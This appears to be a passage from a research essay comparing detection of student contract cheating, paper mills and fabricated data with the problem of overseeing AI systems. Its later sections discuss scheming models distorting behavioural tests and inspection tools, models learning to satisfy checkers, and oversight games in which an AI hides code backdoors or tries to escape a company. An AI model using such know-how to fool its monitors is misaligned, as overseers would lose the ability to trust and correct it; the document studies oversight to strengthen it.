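Measurements of how accurately oral questioning detects work that students didn't write are hard to find. Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University, had an AI tool question students aloud about their assignments. California Insider's *How old school testing is helping stop modern day cheating* reports that many who had submitted thoughtful work couldn't explain basic choices in it after two follow-up questions. This doesn't give a detection rate, and some of those students may have written the work and forgotten their reasons. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student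 work in higher education* (2025) describes a similar prototype, which asks about a specific detail and bases its next question on the answer. A proper test would need work whose origin is known, like the bought assignments that Dawson and Sutherland-Smith planted.

The main drawback of questioning students about their work is the staff time it takes. EducationHQ's *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* suggests a five-minute conversation about an annotated draft, in which the student explains one reference, one revision and any help from AI. For a class of 200, that is almost 17 hours of talking. The International Center for Academic Integrity has also published the view that live reviews of students' work are laborious and not entirely certain to detect misconduct.

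Universities could save time by questioning only a sample of students. Many in the UK already use vivas (oral examinations), but mainly to investigate students they suspect of cheating, according to Times Higher Education's *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*. If a university instead questioned a random tenth of students about each assignment, someone who cheated on ten assignments would have a 65% chance of being questioned about at least one.

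Oral assessment is harder to make fair. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that students with years of practice in discussion will seem to understand more than equally able students without it. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey told them that departments were introducing oral assessments without teaching students how to speak in them.

### Drafts, keystrokes and supervised writing

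A draft history is supposed to show how an argument developed. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, describes a student whose argument fails in the fourth draft and has to be rebuilt, and argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake such a history. Goldbach sells software that records the writing process. The argument works only against tools that produce just a final text, and a chatbot can also write a clumsy first draft. Drafts are better evidence when the university's own system recorded them as the student worked, and better still when the student has to explain the changes.

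Keystroke logs are more detailed, since they record when the writer pressed each key. They can show that a person typed the essay, but the person may have been copying it from another screen. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) points out that no existing keystroke detector had been tested against such copying.

Keystroke timing may help distinguish composing from copying. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.111 between successive keystroke intervals among 300 writers, whereas the timing of copied text is closer to random. The correlation is weak, since one interval accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the next. A checker would therefore need a long log, and a difference between group averages may still be useless for judging one student. *Test Security in Remote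 Testing Age* (2024) reports that researchers at the testing company ETS could reliably tell copying from drafting, but it cites a study that was then still in preparation.

The same paper notes that typing patterns can identify a person, so a school that stores keystroke logs also stores biometric data. The zero-knowledge method is meant to avoid this. The student's software produces a mathematical proof that the log passed certain checks, and the school can verify the proof without seeing the log. This protects privacy, but the proof is no more informative than the checks themselves.

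File metadata, such as who saved a document and when, is easier to collect and easier to remove. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite a report of companies and writing agencies erasing a document's history before submitting the manuscript. A lack of suspicious metadata is therefore no evidence that the named authors wrote the paper, but metadata that somebody forgot to erase can be very informative.

Supervised writing avoids most of these problems because somebody watches the student produce the work. It shows what the student can do without help, and it supplies reliable samples for later comparisons of style. It can't show who wrote last month's essay, and a two-hour exam is a poor test of skills such as research and revision, which students use over several weeks.

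*Making AI work for students* (2026), a joint project between England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and Advance HE, an organisation that supports university teaching, concluded that secure assessment will often be the most effective approach. It found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the skills the work is meant to test, and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy. The report draws on existing literature and conversations with more than 300 students and staff at over 120 institutions, so it describes practice and opinion but doesn't measure how much cheating each method prevents. Its view that AI detectors are unreliable fits the results on humanized text better than the recent results on plain AI text.

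Some universities have already changed their assessments. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes a "two lane model" at the University of Bath, where each assessment must either take place in a closed setting without AI or assume that students will use it. Assessors don't need to detect AI use in the second lane.

Universities still have much to change, however. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* describes a researcher's freedom of information requests to 120 UK universities in 2024, which found that 78% were using remote online exams that counted towards students' marks and only 10% used online invigilation for all of them. McVitty (2026) adds in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that most institutions have little money for the redesign.

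### Marks planted by the AI's maker

An AI developer can also watermark its model's text. In the "green-list" method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the software takes three steps before the model produces each token (a word or part of a word):

1. Combine the previous token with a secret key to get a seed for a random-number generator.
2. Use the generator to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
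3. Slightly raise the scores of the green tokens, then let the model choose as usual.

The lists change from token to token, and there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence, so a reader is unlikely to notice. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists without running the model. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the checker calculates how far that is above the number expected by chance, in standard deviations:

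*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

A text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If 130 are green, *z* is 30/7.1, or 4.2. If each token in an unmarked text is like an independent coin toss, a count that high happens about once in 75,000 texts. Repeated phrases can break this assumption, so the checker should count each one only once.

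Editing weakens a watermark. If a student rewrites enough that green tokens appear only at the chance rate in half of the text, their expected count falls to 115 and *z* to 2.1. In a text four times as long, the same degree of rewriting would leave *z* at 4.2. The watermark is also weak wherever the next word is almost certain, as in a well-known quotation, because raising the scores of the green tokens then has little effect on which word is chosen.

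Even a clear watermark shows only that the words came from a particular model, not who asked for them, whether the rules allowed their use or whether the text is correct. The model's maker also has to add the watermark and either share the key or run the check. A student can use a different company's model, or download one and run it with software that leaves the watermark out.

A signed provenance record accompanies the work instead of being hidden in its wording. The software that creates or edits a file adds an entry to the file's history and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering can be detected. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity published version 2.4 of its specification for these records in April 2026. Schnell cautions that a valid signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. If a student retypes an AI's answer into a new document,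 the new document won't contain the answer's record.

The law can require some cooperation from AI providers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act obliges them to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, so people could dispute whether it covers AI that reworks a student's own essay, which is the hardest case for detectors.

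### Evidence the generator didn't choose

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and court documents | Who planned, analysed or wrote the work | Somebody erased the key files, or a name appears for an innocent reason | Legal access and long delays |
| Oral examination | Whether the student understands the work | A buyer rehearses, or an honest student freezes | Staff time |
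| Draft history | How the text developed | An AI wrote the drafts too | Staff time and some privacy |
| Keystroke log | That a person typed the text | The person was copying | Privacy |
| Supervised writing | What the student can do without help | The task differs too much from the original essay | Staff, rooms and less ambitious assignments |
| Watermark | That a particular model produced the words | Someone edited the text or used an unmarked model | The AI maker's cooperation |

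In the successful cases, the checker saw something that the generator hadn't selected for the checker to see. The drug companies sent their protocols to an ethics committee years before anyone compared them with the articles, and Merck's staff didn't write their emails for a jury. A good follow-up question has the same advantage, since the student can't know it in advance. The advantage shrinks when the generator controls the record, as with an erased file history or drafts that the student assembled afterwards. Someone overseeing an AI system may also be able to inspect its internals and written reasoning, so it matters whether the system can shape those records as well as its finished work.

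## Which features made detection possible, and does AI oversight share them?

The checks that worked best usually had several advantages at once. Mosteller and Wallace, for example, had only two candidates for the disputed Federalist Papers and more than 200,000 words of their known writing, and neither candidate had expected anyone to analyze his use of prepositions. Comparing cases that differ mainly in one feature is a better way to learn how much that feature matters.

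Feedback improved people's ability to detect AI text in a randomized experiment. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Both passages continued the same original text, so they were similar in topic and style. Some participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after every pair. They were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, even though each person judged only 17 pairs.

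Participants who received no feedback were wrong more often when they felt more confident, and at the highest level of confidence they did worse than chance. A few were wrong on most pairs, probably because they were following a backwards rule and had no way to find out that it was wrong.

Milička and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people identified AI writing more accurately when they saw a human text and an AI text side by side than when they judged one text alone.

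| Feature | A case that had it | A case that lacked it | Comparison that best isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside reference | Text copied from a known source | An essay written to order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 89% of disguised research proposals when it had the source, and 1% when it had only the proposal |
| Traces the generator doesn't control | Trial protocols held by an ethics committee | Drafts a student assembles afterwards | Protocols revealed ghost authors in 75% of drug trials, while surveys of authors found 11–13% |
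| Many samples from one generator | The Federalist Papers | One take-home exam answer | Attribution of English novels was reliable with about 5,000 words and mostly wrong with 1,000 |
| Few candidates | Hamilton or Madison | One blogger among 100,000 | People did better with one human and one AI text than with a single text |
| A suspicious checker | Deakin's markers | The markers of Lines's essays | Markers caught 62% of bought work when told to look for it, and none when told nothing |
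| Feedback on past judgements | The Deakin workshop | Ordinary marking | Czech speakers were right 65% of the time with feedback and 55% without |
| A generator that doesn't adapt | A plain request to a chatbot | A student with a humanizer | Pangram caught 97% of AI-written abstracts, and at most 4% after a humanizer had rewritten them |
| Evidence a third party can inspect | Two matching passages | A detector's score | Experts alleged plagiarism in 18 AI research documents, and the authors of the earlier papers confirmed 12 |

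The figures for suspicion and for ghost authors come from different studies of different texts, and those differences may explain part of the gap.

One feature can also make up for the lack of another. A program that compares every essay with a large database can find copying that nobody suspected. But adaptation can undo several of the other features, because a generator with information about what the checker looks for can remove the traces and avoid the sources in the database.

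### Impossible averages

Fabricated science is a good test of this list because the checker wants to know whether the results are real, as well as who wrote them up. A reader can catch some false results with arithmetic alone. Suppose a psychology paper reports that 20 people answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and that the average answer was 3.47. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers could average 3.47.

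This is the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". A reported mean *M* from *N* whole-number answers is possible only if *T*/*N* rounds to *M* for some whole number *T*. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean made up at random has an 80% chance of failing. The chance that ten such means would all pass is about one in ten million.

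The test gets weaker as samples grow. With 50 answers, half of all random means pass. With 100 or more, every two-decimal ending is possible, so the test can't detect anything. Averaging several questionnaire items has the same effect, since 20 people answering five items each give 100 answers.

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) examined 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had more than one. Brown and Heathers requested the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. The calculation takes less than a minute, but the reviewers and editors who let these articles through presumably had no reason to do it.

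GRIM has several of the features in the table. Its reference is arithmetic, which every reader already has, and anyone can repeat the calculation, including the accused. It catches fabricators who don't know about the test or don't bother to check their numbers against it. But an impossible mean doesn't show that anyone committed fraud, because a typing error or a participant who skipped a question can produce one. A fabricator can also evade the test by inventing the 20 individual answers and averaging them, since the resulting mean is always possible, and an AI agent could do this in a moment.

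### Odd paraphrases from paper mills

Paper mills are companies that sell fake research articles. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, noticed published articles in which standard technical terms had turned into nonsense. "Artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", and "signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor". They searched for 30 such phrases and found the most matching articles in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, a reputable journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021, which suggests that nobody read the papers closely.

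The phrases are a side effect of avoiding text matching. Someone copies a published article and puts it through a text spinner, a website that replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus, so that Turnitin finds few matching strings. But the spinner also replaces words in fixed terms such as "artificial intelligence". The person using it either doesn't know the terms are fixed or doesn't read the result, so the altered phrases stay in the text, where a different check can find them.

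The Problematic Paper Screener, which Cabanac and his colleagues launched in 2021, searches the scientific literature for known phrases of this kind. A person then examines each flagged article. This check matters because articles about tortured phrases also contain them, as *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) notes about itself.

The evidence is easy to explain to an outsider, but publishers have been slow to act on it. According to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025), the screener had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different tortured phrases, and publishers had retracted only 2,900 of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing later retracted nearly 100 conference papers, one of which discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of smart grids and smart homes.

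Better software removes this trace. Cabanac and his colleagues at first suspected that advanced language models had produced the phrases. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* reports that Cabanac could later reproduce them with a text spinner but not with language models. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that paraphrases by large language models deceived both people and plagiarism-detection software. A paper mill that switched from a text spinner to a chatbot could therefore keep copying without producing tortured phrases.

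Careless users of chatbots leave other traces. Glynn (2024) collected 768 examples of suspected undeclared AI use in academic papers, mostly by finding typical chatbot wording that the authors had left in. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes invented researchers whose names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, keep recurring. But anyone who knows these signs can look for them and remove them before submitting the text.

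Writers seem to avoid a sign once it becomes well known. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. "Significant", another word ChatGPT favours, continued to become more common. So writers, or the companies that train the models, may remove the signs they hear about and leave the rest. This supports Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's decision not to publish their markers' lists of clues.

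Large samples help when single papers are inconclusive. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, in which hundreds of style words became sharply more common in 2023 and 2024. The increase gave a minimum estimate of how many abstracts AI had helped to write, but didn't show which ones.

Evidence from outside an article can show that it came from a paper mill, whatever the article looks like. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected advertisements for more than 4,000 paper titles or topics from over 200 social media channels and looked for the same papers in the conference proceedings of IEEE, a large engineering organisation. The search found 2,062 of them in 366 volumes of proceedings. At the worst-affected conference, they made up almost a quarter of the papers. The search would have missed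 these papers if they had been sold privately.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

People's failure to recognise bought essays doesn't imply that they will fail to recognise wrong proofs, because a proof's validity depends only on the proof, while a text's authorship is a fact about its history. This is a good reason not to apply the results to work that somebody can check completely. The difference matters less for a research report, because its accuracy also depends on history, such as whether an AI agent really ran the experiment. GRIM can rule out some invented averages because they are arithmetically impossible, but an average that is possible may also be invented.

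The overseer of an AI system also already knows that an AI did the work, which is what a plagiarism investigator is trying to discover. Programs that identify authors or AI text are therefore largely irrelevant to the overseer, who instead needs to know things like whether the system left out a failed test. Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to keep a reviewer alert. The markers at Reading had the same general awareness and still missed nearly all of GPT-4's exam answers.

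A more serious objection is that the cheats were rarely much more capable than the people checking them. The assignments in the Deakin studies were poor. Deakin University (2018) advised markers to look for missing sections and the wrong theory, because some sellers had used medical theories of development where the assignment asked for psychological ones. A marker who knows the subject better than the writer can find these faults. Even GPT-4 at Reading only outperformed undergraduates, not their lecturers.

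The record therefore contains few examples of people judging work they couldn't have done. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of a huge team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory. He doubts they could do it even if they could split the job into small tasks and hear AI systems debate the disputed points. We can't extend detection rates from essay marking to a gap in ability that large, and if those rates are misleading, they are probably too optimistic.

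Training also makes an AI system adapt faster than an essay seller can. A seller hears about a few complaints and may never learn what gave an essay away. In training, a developer can adjust a model after every batch of ratings, so the model can learn to satisfy its judges without anyone intending to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the remaining errors may be unlike human ones. They give the example of an AI agent that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. These differences suggest that the history of cheating understates how well a generator can adapt, which gives more reason for concern about oversight.

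Finally, the cases nobody detected are missing from the record. In the survey of Australian academics, just under 40% said they had spotted what they took to be contract cheating at least five times. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* argues that most cases probably go undetected, given how many students each academic teaches and how many students admit to paying for work. Glynn's collection likewise can't include authors who deleted the chatbot's remarks. Experiments with planted work avoid this problem, so most of the comparisons in the table come from them. But researchers can plant only the kinds of cheating, or the kinds of flaws in AI work, that they have thought of.

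### What an overseer can do that a teacher can't

A teacher gets one essay from each student, but someone overseeing an AI system can give it the same task a hundred times, reword the instructions, and compare the answers of copies that have no memory of one another. These repeated answers provide the large samples that stylometry needs and teachers rarely have. If the copies disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong.

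Agreement between copies is less informative, because copies can share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each providing evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong only once in ten billion cases. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, they will all be wrong 10% of the time. Reviewers who don't know about the shared assumption will be far too confident.

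An overseer may also be able to read a system's written reasoning and examine its internal computations, which could be better process evidence than any draft history. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Like Merck's emails, the reasoning is useful because it was not written to satisfy the people now reading it. It will become much less reliable if developers start rewarding models for reasoning that looks innocent.

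Similarly, Carlsmith argues that a scheming AI could distort the results of behavioral tests, and that one able to manipulate its own internal states might also mislead the tools for inspecting them. People judging a human colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so reviewers have to rely more on the work itself.

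Overseers can also use other AI systems as reviewers. These can treat every piece of work as suspect without getting tired, and developers can train them on work with known, planted flaws, which provides the feedback that ordinary markers lack. But these reviewers may have learned from much of the same data as the system they are checking, so they may miss the same errors.

There is also a commercial reason to expect progress. Carlsmith notes that companies need reliable evaluation to automate almost any kind of skilled work, so they will invest in it whether or not they care about safety. He adds that this progress may come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

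So AI oversight can have many samples, suspicion and feedback if overseers arrange for them. They can narrow the candidates by asking a reviewer which of two answers contains the error. Traces that the system doesn't control are available now, but may not last. The other three features are hardest to get for the work that matters most. New research often has no known answer to compare it with, training makes the system adapt, and an outside person can't inspect an argument that only another AI can follow. Overseers have much better access to the generator than teachers do, but that access doesn't make up for the lack of an independent answer.

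### Four predictions

If these features explain the record, they should also affect how well people and programs check AI work. The record differs too much from AI oversight to predict exact detection rates, but it supports four predictions that experiments can test.

1. **Reviewers who aren't looking for faults will miss most of them.** Markers who had no particular reason to suspect an essay caught almost none of the bought or AI-written work, and journal reviewers passed impossible averages that they could have checked in a minute. The problem may get worse as AI systems improve, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong for weeks has less reason to look. An experiment in which reviewers caught most planted flaws without any warning would count against this prediction.

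2. **Errors will become harder to see as the generator improves.** Capable writers don't leave out sections or turn artificial intelligence into "counterfeit consciousness", and training on approval removes the mistakes that raters notice. This prediction is about the share of errors that a given reviewer catches, not the total number. Suppose an older system gets 20 tasks out of 100 wrong and the reviewer catches 15 of the errors, while a newer system gets five wrong and the reviewer catches one. Four errors now get through instead of five, but the reviewer's detection rate has fallen from 75% to 20%. AI-text detection might seem to be a counterexample, since it has improved along with the models. But the detectors improved too, and developers had little reason to train away a chatbot's style.

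3. **An outside reference will make the checker's ability matter less.** In Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, GPT-4o caught far more disguised plagiarism than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the models had only the proposal, but the two did almost equally well when they also had the source. Some of the original difference may reflect how readily each model made accusations, because the test included no innocent proposals. For AI work, the reference could be a known answer, a repeated experiment or a formal statement that people have checked. It has to be independent of the system, since software tests written by the same AI may share its mistakes.

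4. **Accuracy measured on generators that don't adapt will overstate accuracy on those that do.** Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a model to paraphrase AI text. It cut one detector's success from 70.3% to 4.6%, with the false-positive rate held at 1%. They paraphrased each text only once, whereas a determined cheat could keep trying until one version passed. The size of the drop varies a great deal, since disguise only halved the accuracy of stylometry in the experiment with a control group. So a company that tests its reviewers on flaws planted by its own staff should expect them to do worse against a system that has learned what reviewers miss, but it can't tell from these studies how much worse.

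Krishna and colleagues also tested a defence that bears on the third prediction. A developer stores everything its model writes and searches that database for passages with the same meaning as a suspicious text. This caught 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, again with 1% false positives. They point out that the search doesn't depend on the quality of the AI's writing, so a better generator doesn't escape it just by writing more like a person.

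Cheats can still adapt when detectors have a reference, though. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing could reduce the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%. It is unclear whether the text still had its original meaning after that. If it didn't, the cheat escaped detection only by ruining the essay. Someone checking for errors would benefit from a reference like this, which would make doing the work properly the only way to pass.

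## How well do AI models catch the errors of stronger models?

The predictions about stronger generators and outside references are hard to test on people, because a researcher would need a generator more capable than the people checking it and would have to know which of its answers were wrong. Both are easy to arrange with AI models. The researcher sets the capability gap by choosing which model generates and which one verifies, and uses problems with known answers that the verifier doesn't see. A model can also judge thousands of solutions, whereas in Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's larger study, 15 markers judged 40 assignments each.

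The drawback is that models may not make the same mistakes as people. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how three small models and 19 undergraduates judged the same answers to competition mathematics problems. Under the best-matched conditions, the models' agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Results from models are therefore a rough guide to what people would do.

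### Recognising an answer and producing one

Researchers measure the generation-verification gap by testing whether a model can produce a correct answer and whether it can recognise one. "What is the capital of France?" tests generation, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" test verification. A model can get about half of the verification questions right by answering yes or no at random, so *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) defines a verification score that counts only accuracy above what a model could get by always giving whichever answer is more often correct.

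The gap compares two abilities of the same model, but an overseer needs to know how well a model can check the work of a more capable one.

### When the generator gets stronger

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 models, each as both generator and verifier. Fourteen were open models of widely varying size, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems all had known answers: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 about college-level knowledge and 901 in language reasoning. The experiment had four steps:

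1. Each generator answered each problem 64 times.
2. The researchers picked eight of those answers, four right and four wrong where possible.
3. Each verifier read the problem and the worked solution, reasoned about them in writing, and gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.
4. The researchers calculated the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejected, which is its sensitivity, and the share of right ones that it accepted.

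In all three subjects, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions as the generators improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of correct solutions, and this share approached 100% for the strongest generators. Verifiers were therefore more likely to approve a strong generator's solution whether or not it was right.

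Zhou and colleagues measured this only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the strong generators weren't just failing on a separate set of harder problems. The kind of mistake seems to matter more. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong.

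On harder problems, verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had compared the solution with its own wrong answer.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers too. On hard mathematics problems, however, verifiers' average accuracy across correct and incorrect answers levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On hard language problems, verifiers did worse than guessing.

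Zhou and colleagues also measured how much checking improves results in practice, by keeping only the answers that a verifier accepted. This helped weaker generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B, and filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut the gap to 2.5 points. With strong generators, neither GPT-4o nor the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved the results by more than about ten points, so GPT-4o was little better as a filter.

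This is good evidence that errors get harder to catch as generators improve, even though nobody had trained these generators to get past a verifier. But the problems all had a single correct answer, and the models are now old.

### Checking one's own steps

The results of *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sound more hopeful. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and judged 58% of the steps correct. Each model then graded its own steps, and on most problems it graded a larger share correctly than it had written correctly.

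The two studies are compatible, partly because this one compares a model's grading with its own writing. A model can easily do better at grading on this comparison while missing most of its errors. Suppose it writes 100 steps and 60 are correct. If it approves all 100, it agrees with the experts on 60, so it grades as well as it writes. If it instead rejects five of the 40 faulty steps and approves the rest, it agrees with the experts on 65, and grading looks easier than writing even though it missed 35 errors.

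Many weak verifiers did approve almost everything. Pandit and colleagues scored 29 models by averaging the share of correct steps each model accepted and the share of faulty steps it rejected. GPT-5 scored highest at 87%, Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly large model, scored 54%, and the lowest score was below the 50% expected from guessing. The study also directly supports Zhou and colleagues, since all three models whose work was being checked caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

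### Newer models still approve flawed proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 AI-written, expert-graded proofs in university-level mathematics. The table shows how well some of the models checked these proofs and how often they wrote correct proofs themselves for a separate set of undergraduate problems.

| Model | Own proofs correct | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
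|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best models at writing proofs but among the worst at rejecting flawed ones. It rejected about the same share of flawed proofs as gpt-oss-120b, which could write only a third as many correct proofs. So a company can't assume that its best model at writing proofs is also its best at checking them.

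Some correct rejections were also partly luck. When Kong and colleagues also required the verifier to identify the real error, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. These proofs were harder to judge than most because the researchers had chosen those on which an automatic checker gave inconsistent verdicts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

A weaker verifier can also improve a lot with better instructions. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that small open models came within about ten percentage points of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging olympiad proofs, though they accepted more flawed ones. The researchers then looked for prompts that made errors easier to find. With one, the model had to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.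 Using 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of 140 known errors, but some of the prompts also led it to reject over a third of correct proofs. Requiring approval from at least eight of 12 differently prompted checks gave a better balance. On one set of proofs, this raised the average of the small model Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones from 75.5% to 85.2%.

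This resembles what happened when Gupta and Pruthi told experts to look for the source of each research proposal. Some failures that seem to show a lack of ability come from not looking in the right way.

Zhu and colleagues compared generators of different strengths, which neither of the previous two studies did. They had small models judge the answers of seven other models, with and without the explanations. The more accurate a model was, the less its explanations tended to help the small models tell right answers from wrong ones, and they had trouble mainly with the wrong answers.

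They also followed a small open model, Tulu 3.1-8B, through its training. The most telling cases were wrong answers to school mathematics problems that raters had accepted when shown no explanation. Raters rejected 72% of these answers when shown explanations from an earlier stage of training, but only 60% when shown explanations from after the developers had trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. Bowkis and colleagues would expect this from training on approval, though it is one result from one small model.

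### Oversight as a game

All of these errors were honest mistakes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model is trying to get past its overseer. It treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the Guard.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*:

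probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini should therefore win about 9% of games. But a model can be better at one game than another, so Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. They then related these to a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A gap of 400 in the general rating means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. At that gap, the Guard's chance of winning depends on how much general ability helps each side in the game.

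| Game | What happens | Estimated success with a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard picks one | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five Guards try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | The Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard inspects the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and the Guard monitors it | 9.4% |

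The figure for debate looks the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

These percentages are extrapolations from lines fitted to the game results. They also assume that a developer can oversee a strong model in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 60% chance each would succeed only 36% of the time. Engels and colleagues used whichever number of stages gave the best result, so a poor choice of that number doesn't explain the low percentages.

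The results of the games are more mixed. In debate and wargames, greater capability helped the Guards but hardly helped the Houdinis. In Mafia, general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis. Backdoored code was the only game where it helped the Houdinis more, because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. The Guards were no worse at finding a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

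That last result goes against the prediction that stronger models produce flaws that are harder to see. A possible explanation is that a strong model avoids obvious mistakes when it is trying to be correct, so those it still makes are harder to spot, whereas a flaw it inserts on request can be obvious. *HALLMARK* (2026) provides some support. Two AI checkers caught about 72–73% of the false references that GPT-5.1 had invented, compared with 87–94% of those that researchers had made by mechanically altering references. So a company that tests its reviewers with planted flaws may overestimate how many natural ones they catch.

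The games differ from real oversight in several ways. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive but didn't train them to, so none had learned what a particular Guard misses. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests, and many would have been obvious to a person. A real attack could also be spread over several files. In the wargames, another model decided whether the AI had escaped, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The debates rely on the two debaters opposing each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

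Training a model against a checker can make the checker's scores much less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a model trained with an automatic checker that scored its reasoning. When researchers reworded the model's answers, 43% of its gain in score disappeared. Much of the gain evidently came from learning to phrase answers in ways that checker favored.

### When the only reference is the model's own knowledge

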